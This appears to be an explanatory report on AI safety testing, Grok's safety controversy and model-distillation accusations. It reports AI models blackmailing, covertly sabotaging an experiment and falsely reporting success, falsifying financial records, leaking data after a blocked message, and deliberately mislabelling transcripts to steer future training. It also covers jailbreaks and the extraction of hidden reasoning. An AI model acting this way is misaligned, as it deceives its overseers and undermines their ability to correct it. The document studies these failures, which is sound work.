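Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate partly because Anthropic had rewritten the test's prompts until Opus 4 and another Claude model, Sonnet 3.6, misbehaved more often. Nobody had fitted the scenarios to Gemini or Grok, so their high rates are strong evidence that the problem was not limited to Claude. Low rates are much weaker evidence that a model won't blackmail. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed anyone with the standard prompt, but did so in 12% of runs after the researchers made a small addition to it.

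Anthropic classified the results with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and simple text matching. Using its own model seems unlikely to have distorted the results much, since it is usually clear whether an email contains a threat, and Claude's own results were not good. Anthropic also published its code.

A more serious doubt is whether the tests were realistic. In a separate experiment, the researchers told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model's statements about its beliefs can be trusted, this suggests that the main results may understate the danger. On the other hand, real agents usually have more than one option. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in actual use, and an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered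 Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

### Petri and the comparisons in system cards

Writing test scenarios by hand is slow, and Petri automates most of it. A researcher supplies a short instruction, and an AI auditor improvises the rest of the test, as Anthropic's agents did in the 2025 exchange. For example, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes an instruction about sycophancy towards someone in a manic episode. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

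In October 2025, Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models on 111 instructions, accessing all of them through a public API. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 was the most inclined of seven models to report apparent wrongdoing by its employer, and GPT-5 was the least. Some models tried to expose conduct that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets.

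Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger comparison, with 181 instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well, and better than the other models. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users at a high rate. Researchers reading the transcripts found that it often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them. The researchers also made the scenarios more realistic, which reduced visible signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Those signs remained much more common in recent Claude models than in Gemini 3 Pro, so Claude's good scores are somewhat harder to trust than Gemini's.

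For this comparison, Anthropic turned off reasoning in its own and OpenAI's models, hoping to see more varied behaviour. Many customers use these models with reasoning on, and OpenAI's jailbreak tests in 2025 had shown that reasoning can make a large difference.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so when a system card compares a new Claude model with its competitors, the Claude model may have had more practice at the problems, as OpenAI's own models may have had in its 2025 tests. The new Claude model also tends to be the newest in the comparison, with several months' more work behind it than some of the others. Neither advantage involves dishonesty, and both would apply to OpenAI or Google if they published comparisons made with their own tools.

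### Sabotage, fraud and leaks in 2026

In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published a follow-up to the blackmail study. They used Petri to run scenarios in simulated workplaces, searched for serious failures, and described the clearest cases. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, and one, Robert Kirk, works at the UK AI Security Institute.

In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that it believed would stop another model from withdrawing its consent, and the project lead had overruled it. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it. The program ran for three hours and changed nothing. Gemini reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked whether the program had used the approved files.

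In another test, a founder winding up his company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later replaced the record of the payment with a vague entry. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In a different run, GPT-5.5 instead warned investors from the founder's laptop while he was away.

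In the whistleblowing case, Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic. It found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate a safety result and reported this to the leadership, who told it to drop the matter. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior researcher, kept her informed as the pressure grew, and drafted the question that she posted to researchers at other companies. At the same time, it told her that it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower.

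The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 sorted the results. The last column counts only leaks by the model itself, because the researchers had no reliable automatic way to detect coaching.

| Model | Secretly altered the experiment | Altered it but told the team | Tampered with financial records | Leaked confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
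| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

Twenty runs are enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage was not due to chance, but too few for most finer comparisons. A model that leaked nothing in 20 runs could still have a true leak rate of up to about 16%, so the differences in the last column are probably not meaningful.

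Claude did well on fraud even though the researchers had refined that scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, which should have made it harder for Claude than for Grok or DeepSeek. They refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may partly explain Gemini's high count, but Opus 4.5 faced the same disadvantage and never acted in secret. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, far more often than any model from another company. It was only slightly more likely to sabotage the experiment secretly in those runs than in the rest (7 of 12, against 4 of 8).

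The researchers judged Gemini's behaviour against Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, because Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini. One company's rules are an odd standard for another's product, but the choice makes little difference when agents falsify research, which Google would hardly want either. It matters more for the runs in which models openly altered the experiment, which some people might see as defensible.

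#### Dishonest labels

Claude did worst on the fourth failure. Each model had to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, either to assist an experiment meant to distress AI models or to help with surveillance of citizens. The label depended only on whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, so "non-compliant" was always correct. But the prompt added that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way.

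Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and four other Claude models did so between 62.2% and 83.3% of the time. The error rates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ranged from 1.1% to 14.4%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that transcripts labelled "compliant" would serve as the bad examples, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the model must have been responding to the consequence. In its summarised reasoning, Mythos Preview acknowledged that one transcript showed a refusal, then labelled it compliant because the true label would teach future models not to refuse.

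The researchers point out that this comparison is unfair to Claude, because they chose refusals on matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and did not look for subjects that might have the same effect on GPT or Gemini. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Some Claude models still gave false labels when the prompt explicitly allowed them to abstain.

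The finding is awkward for Anthropic, which relied heavily on Claude as a grader when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. Anthropic probably didn't tell those graders how their scores would be used, but Mythos Preview mislabelled 27.8% of the transcripts even without the sentence about consequences.

### Whether graders favour their own family

A grader can also be biased without any such motive. If a GPT model prefers answers from other GPT models, this may be favouritism, or the answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. They used open-weight models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), collected 9,312 judgements on pairs of answers, and never let a model judge its own answers.

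Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when a Qwen model was the judge and 54.4% when the judge came from another family, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families did better with judges from their own family, with gains ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaging 6.7. A simpler calculation compares how much a judge favours its own family with how much it favours the others. Because Qwen wrote better answers, that calculation made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, although both had an advantage of 7.6 points.

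An advantage of 6.7 points is large compared with the differences often found in such tests. It exceeds eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known ranking.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the judges' preference for their own family's text. They found that text about twice as predictable, word by word, as text from other families, and the statistical effect of family shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues took this into account. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the models' names won't solve the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) supports this. Eight AI judges ranked medical answers without knowing which model had written them, and still placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did, although one of the two was the judge's own.

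The bias varies greatly with the judge and the task:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.
- *UDA* (2025) measured how judges rated their own answers on one set of questions, compared with other judges' ratings. The results ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio that is above 1 when a judge gives relatives more undeserved credit than it gives other models. GPT-5 scored 11.91 on programming tasks. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.72 on medical answers, which means that it was harsher on its relatives.

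To correct a comparison for grader bias, a tester would therefore have to measure the bias of its own grader on its own test, rather than subtract a standard amount.

Most of these experiments concern the quality of answers, and favouritism may be weaker when models judge whether an answer is safe. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used models from several companies as judges and found no strong tendency to excuse models from their own families. However, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated the same action as safer when they believed they had taken it themselves.

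The risk from a biased grader also depends on what it has to decide. Bias has little room to affect a factual judgment, such as whether a model changed a financial record, but much more room to affect a score for how "concerning" a long conversation was. A small bias could produce a result like Sonnet 4.5's narrow lead over GPT-5 in the first Petri comparison.

#### What testers have tried

Anthropic has sometimes checked Claude's grades against a rival's. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second round of grading by GPT-5 on 250 prompts, for a comparison of political even-handedness. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. Researchers looked into the disagreement and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded neutral but didn't address the request. The models were grading by different standards, which averaging their grades would not have revealed.

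Petri 2.0 used two auditors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every transcript. This reduces favouritism but does not remove it. Suppose each of the three judges adds 6.7 points to its own family's score. After averaging, Claude, Gemini and GPT models each gain about 2.2 points, while Grok, which has no judge on the panel, gains nothing. The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI would still be fair, but xAI would be at a disadvantage. A bias of this size would not explain away the finding that Grok 4 deceived users, because that finding rests partly on people reading the transcripts. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of its verdicts, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

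Lynch and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-5.5, made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Any favouritism should have helped OpenAI's models, but GPT-5.5 classified 13 of its own 20 runs as tampering with records. The researchers also labelled the transcripts in the mislabelling experiment by hand, and labels from two other companies' models agreed with theirs.

Anyone can check such results by reading the 760 published transcripts behind the table of sabotage, fraud and leaks, or by running Petri on a model of their choice. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri in its tests of Sonnet 4.5. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a more realistic tool that the institute built on Petri to simulate a coding agent inside an AI company. Signal and Syntax reported that in May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see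 the tool's results as neutral.

Even with a neutral owner, a developer still chooses which scenarios it runs and which results it publishes. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to agree on fixed, shared versions of their scenarios that favour no company's models. That would make it harder to choose tests after seeing the results, but developers could train their models to pass the fixed versions.

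## Researchers' criticism of xAI over Grok

In July 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. They could only infer how much safety testing xAI had done, and neither reported testing the model himself. xAI published a card six weeks after the release and has published them for later models. Grok still produced non-consensual sexual images of women and children for weeks around the start of 2026.

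### From the antisemitic posts to the companions

On 8 July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on the social network X, where it answers users' questions, and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took the chatbot offline and later apologised. In an explanation that Willison (2025) reproduced on 12 July, the company blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". A few weeks before the posts, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in conversations with users, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*.

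Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that the instructions were the whole explanation. He argued that other models do not turn to racism and Nazism after a small change to the system prompt, so xAI must have been less careful about the safety of the model itself.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. It had planned the release before they appeared, PolitiFact reports. Musk and his team spent an hour demonstrating the new model without mentioning them, as Axios noted in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

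An older model had written the posts, but Grok 4 soon had related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI acknowledged both faults on 15 July and changed the prompt. Willison quotes a new instruction that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok".

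By then xAI had also launched AI companions, among them a sexualised anime girl and an aggressive panda.

Outsiders had noticed the missing system card before the rival researchers wrote about it. Willison remarked on it on 10 July. At about the same time, an anonymous researcher published *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* on the forum LessWrong, after getting dangerous instructions from the model without a sophisticated jailbreak. The researcher concluded that xAI had probably done little to look for such failures before release.

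### What Marks and Barak wrote

Marks, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, posted first, on 13 July. He called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests and said this broke with the practice of other major developers. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him wondering which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks cited the searches for Musk's views as an example of worrying behaviour that xAI had not documented.

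Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, also criticised xAI on 15 July, in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #125*. He called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and the MechaHitler posts "the smallest problem". He objected to the missing system card, and said that the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He added that xAI's companions were an attempt to amplify the industry's worst existing problems with emotional dependence.

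He also argued that preventing everyday harms and preventing catastrophes often require the same work, including testing models, publishing the results and monitoring models after release. If the industry doesn't practise this now, he wrote, it will be unprepared for larger risks.

Barak said he had been reluctant to post because he worked at a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". This is only weak evidence of his motives, because someone trying to damage a competitor would probably write the same. xAI was trying to sell its models to the Pentagon and to businesses, so OpenAI and Anthropic both stood to gain if customers thought Grok was unsafe. But Barak's motives matter little for claims that readers could check themselves.

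### How well founded the claims were

| Claim | Critic | Support in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI had published no system card for Grok 4 | Both | Anyone could confirm it |
| Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering political questions | Marks | Users' examples, which xAI then confirmed |
| Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods | Barak | Anyone could test it, and the anonymous researcher had reported similar results |
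| The companions amplified emotional dependence | Barak | His judgement of a public product |
| xAI might have done no safety training | Barak | Inference from the missing card and the model's answers |
| Unlike its rivals, xAI did not assess safety before release and document the findings | Marks | The lack of documents was plain, but the lack of tests was an inference |

Marks's last claim is ambiguous. Read strictly, it was true even if xAI had tested Grok 4 thoroughly, because the company had documented nothing. But many readers would have taken it to mean that xAI had done no tests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI on safety, called it "false" to suggest that the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*). He gave no results,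 and as an adviser he had an interest in defending xAI.

Hendrycks's reply also didn't answer Barak's complaint. A company can test for dangerous capabilities, learn that its model can provide a lot of information about chemical weapons, and still release it without training it to refuse questions about them.

A missing safety report is stronger evidence that a developer skipped testing if that developer usually publishes its results. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a developer did no safety tests. A missing report raises that chance to 71% if the developer publishes 90% of the time when it has done tests, but only to 22% if it publishes 10% of the time. xAI is closer to the second case, because it had also released earlier Grok models without safety reports. One could reasonably suspect a company that never publishes of testing less than others, but the missing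 report for Grok 4 added little to that suspicion.

Neither critic seems to have used knowledge that only a competitor would have. They knew from working at a frontier developer what such companies normally do before a release, but other people knew this too. Steven Adler, an independent researcher who used to lead safety teams at OpenAI, expressed a similar concern to TechCrunch.

Barak and Marks could probably have tested the model. xAI sold API access to Grok 4 from $3 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, and Anthropic had included Grok 3 Beta in the blackmail study it published that June. If they had published even a few dozen prompts, with the answers from Grok 4 and from their employers' models, readers could have repeated the test. Barak may have tried some prompts before writing that the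 model gave advice on weapons and suicide, but he did not say so.

Microsoft tested Grok 4 and sells access to it through its Azure cloud service. Its product page, *Grok 4*, warns customers that the model was less aligned than others Microsoft had evaluated and offered on Azure, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks and a higher risk of producing harmful content. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, so it is not a neutral judge, but a company has little reason to warn buyers about a product it sells unless it believes the warning.

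### Lapses at other developers

Barak wrote that every other frontier lab "at the very least publishes a model card with some evaluations", and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This overstated the record of OpenAI, his employer. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI had decided not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro months after unveiling the model.

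Marks was more careful, conceding that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "have issues", but he argued that these companies at least assessed their models and documented something. Al-Sibai's article mentions this concession only in relation to Google and OpenAI, and omits Anthropic, Marks's employer.

His distinction is mostly fair. A late report still lets outsiders check a company's work, and a company that skips one model is more open than one that has never published a report. But GPT-4.1 is an awkward case, because Anthropic's researchers had just finished the tests in which it helped a simulated user plan an attack. A model can evidently be dangerous enough to need a safety report even if it isn't its developer's most capable one.

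The complaint about emotional dependence also applied partly to OpenAI, which had withdrawn an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o that spring. Barak indirectly acknowledged this by describing these as problems "we currently have". Mowshowitz praised him for speaking out but thought his thread was "entirely too generous" and OpenAI's own precautions were clearly insufficient. The Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer likewise found that no major developer was adequately addressing the risks.

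### The model card of August 2025

xAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for comment, or when *Fortune* asked whether a system card existed. On 20 August it published one, together with a policy for managing risks.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) confirmed that the critics had been right to want the information. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 got up to 71% of the questions right, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had deployed filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons. On the company's own set of thousands of harmful requests, the model answered almost none, even with jailbreaks. It completed 14% of harmful tasks in a test of agents, and lied in 43% of cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict their own beliefs.

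The card does not show whether xAI had done enough before the July release, because it describes the versions available to customers in August and gives no dates for the tests. xAI mentioned safety training but relied heavily on the system prompt, which contained its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. xAI could have added both after the criticism.

A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, gives some reason to think this is what happened. A week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied when asked plainly how to make a nerve agent. It stopped soon afterwards, and the post dates the new instructions against misuse to late August. The refusal scores may also be near-perfect because xAI tested requests that showed a clear intention to cause harm. Someone who simply asks how to make a poison hasn't stated any intention.

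The post makes two further criticisms. The first concerns tests of hacking ability, some of which the card originally attributed to the UK AI Security Institute. xAI removed the institute's name within two days without announcing the change, but continued to cite "third-party testing". The second is that the 50% limit xAI set itself for dishonesty on MASK is far too high and a poor measure of whether a model might pursue goals of its own. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the result mattered little for a programming model.

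Before xAI published a limit, nobody could have caught it breaking one. The most useful result of the new documents is probably that outsiders could compare xAI's claims with the model's behaviour, instead of having to infer what xAI was doing from its silence.

Later model cards also partly answered Barak's question about safety training. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the company trained that model on examples of correct refusals and assessed its safety before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes training the model to reason about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests. These descriptions don't cover the original Grok 4's training, but they suggest that xAI came to rely less on the prompt alone.

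### How much credit the critics deserve

The critics probably hastened xAI's first model card, but xAI has not explained why it published one, and it may have had other reasons. It had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Its risk policy was about three months overdue by its own timetable. TechCrunch, *Fortune* and others had also reported on the missing card, although they might have paid it less attention if nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic had complained.

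Regulation was another reason. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #127* that xAI had partly signed the European Union's code of practice for AI that summer, and the card mentions that Grok 4 was available to customers in the EU. In California, state senator Scott Wiener was promoting a bill to make large developers publish safety reports. It became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Two days earlier, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework and stated that it complied with the act.

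xAI seems to have kept publishing more because of the law than because of the criticism, since a legal duty applies to every new model, while public attention to a missing document fades quickly. The law can't be the whole reason, because xAI published some of the cards before the act took effect, though it may have been preparing for it. The critics may also have helped the bill indirectly, since TechCrunch observed at the time that xAI was strengthening the case for such laws.

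A year after the criticism, Musk proposed that xAI and its competitors test one another's models before release.

#### The image scandal

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, published in November 2025, described input filters that rejected requests for child sexual abuse material. Soon afterwards, xAI let Grok generate non-consensual pornographic images of women and children for weeks before it intervened, CNN reported in February 2026. The card covered a language model, so the filters may never have applied to the image tool. If so, the documentation that critics had demanded did not cover the most harmful part of the product.

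Former employees described xAI more harshly than Barak or Marks had. According to The Decoder, one told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. This person could have seen things that a competitor could only infer. But the source was anonymous and had left the company, and the remarks do not establish which tests xAI ran on Grok 4 in July 2025.

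CNN's account of the backlash does not cite Barak, Marks or any other researcher from a rival developer. Some may have posted about the images without attracting attention. Their expertise was also less necessary than in 2025, because anyone can see the harm in a sexual image of a child, whereas few people outside the industry would notice a missing system card.

### Employees who speak for themselves

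Barak and Marks posted on their own accounts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented when TechCrunch asked. The headline of Al-Sibai's article still described OpenAI and Anthropic as horrified, although the article was about individual researchers. When a company publishes a test of a competitor's model, it can be held to its methods and results. It can also benefit from an employee's post criticising a competitor, without being committed to anything the post says.

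Employees usually risk less by criticising a competitor than by criticising their own employer. Many of those who criticised their own companies in early 2026 did so as they resigned. Zoë Hitzig, for example, left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril". If researchers freely criticise other companies but wait until they resign to criticise their own, what employees say publicly about their own company will make it look better than it should.

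Commercial ties can also discourage criticism. Willison (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre, so an Anthropic researcher who criticises xAI is now criticising an important supplier. There is no evidence that the deal has silenced anyone, and it came too late to explain any silence about the images.

Marks has since spoken about his own industry in much stronger terms. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were caught in a race. His experience at both companies let him compare their cultures, which tests of their models don't measure.

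Marks responded in a personal capacity with his own thread. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction" and that the most senior employees are the most worried. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

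Other employees had signed a joint appeal that July asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatories from leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan counted more than 1,300. A joint letter gives each signatory some protection, and no single competitor gains much from it because it criticises the whole industry.

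Marks's later statements make it less likely that he criticised xAI just to promote Anthropic. Some conflict of interest remains, because Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by arguing that less careful companies would otherwise get there first, and criticism of xAI supports that argument. Warnings of extinction can also advertise the power of a company's technology. But Marks added that nobody can yet reliably align such systems, and that current methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly as early as the following month, and is unlikely to have chosen that message for investors.

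## Accusations that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers copied American models

By September 2026 Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of training their own models on Claude's answers, mostly obtained through fake accounts. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chinese developers very probably did collect answers on a large scale, although the logs that would prove it are private. How much this contributed to their models' abilities is far less certain. American companies do it too. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology to train its own models.

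### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at programming. It sends thousands of programming tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, through an API and stores the answers. It discards answers that fail automatic checks, then trains its own model, the student, to give the remaining answers to the same tasks. For each answer, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

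*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the task, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gives to that token after the ones before it. *L* is small when the student gives every token of the teacher's answer a high probability. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new tasks in the teacher's way as well.

A company can distil its own model more efficiently than an API customer can. If the teacher gave one token a probability of 70% and two others 20% and 10%, the company can train the student on all three figures, whereas an API customer usually sees only the token the teacher produced.

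Answers are more useful for training if they include the teacher's reasoning. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from customers, so copiers try to make the model reveal or reconstruct it. The teacher can also score several answers written by the student, and reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers this way.

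All this is routine when a company owns both models, or when the teacher's licence allows it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* calls distillation "adversarial" when it is covert or breaks the developer's terms. The forum concedes that every method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect. For example, a request to grade an answer against a list of criteria might come from a copier or from a researcher running a safety test.

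### Whether it is illegal

Accusations of copying raise three separate questions: whether the copying happened, whether it was unlawful, and how much of the copier's ability it explains. Copying that breaks a contract can contribute little to the developer's own model, while a developer can gain a lot from copying that breaks no law.

The contract question is the easiest to answer. A Chinese developer that did what Anthropic describes almost certainly broke Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid using Claude to train competing models without approval. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China.

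Whether the alleged copying also broke the law depends on the details. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud, but Anthropic attributes much of this to proxy services that resell access, and a prosecutor would have to show what the accused developer knew. Google calls distillation intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Copyright seems a weak basis for that charge, because American law protects only works with a human author and a model's answers mostly have none. A trade secret claim might be stronger if the copier extracted reasoning that the model's owner had deliberately hidden.

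### The accusations in order

OpenAI made its first accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but it didn't publish the evidence.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo which, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences. OpenAI was more specific this time about who was responsible, and linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees. Just Security quotes the memo as saying that these employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models". Google said at about the same time that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

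Anthropic's accusation on 23 February was much more detailed. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic said that DeepSeek mainly targeted Claude's reasoning and grading, Moonshot its reasoning, coding and tool use, and MiniMax its coding and tool use.

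In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting more responses than those three companies together (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the figures again and added Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime to the list of accused companies.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
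|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure; bought transcripts from data vendors |

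Anthropic's February post did not give the period its figures covered, so the two columns do not show how fast the collection grew. But at July's average rate, DeepSeek would have matched the total reported for it in February in a little over four hours.

On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign, first observed in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, though *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, and did not break its encryption or get into a database. The word "bypass" in Johnson's headline could therefore mislead.

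#### The US agencies' advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had already made the broadest accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Government agencies can have evidence that companies lack, such as intercepted messages, but their account of DeepSeek contains an error. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several American models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. Those three all came out at least five months after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the agencies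 give.

The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence. Distilling such a model is authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

The agencies' most important claim about Moonshot is that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts had already challenged American claims about the model in July, pointing to the lack of evidence, and that some credited its technical innovations. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot says the company mostly used Opus models and doesn't mention Fable. The only developer Anthropic describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which it says gave up. Anthropic may have left something out, but its published account does not support the agencies' claim.

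### How far the logs can be trusted

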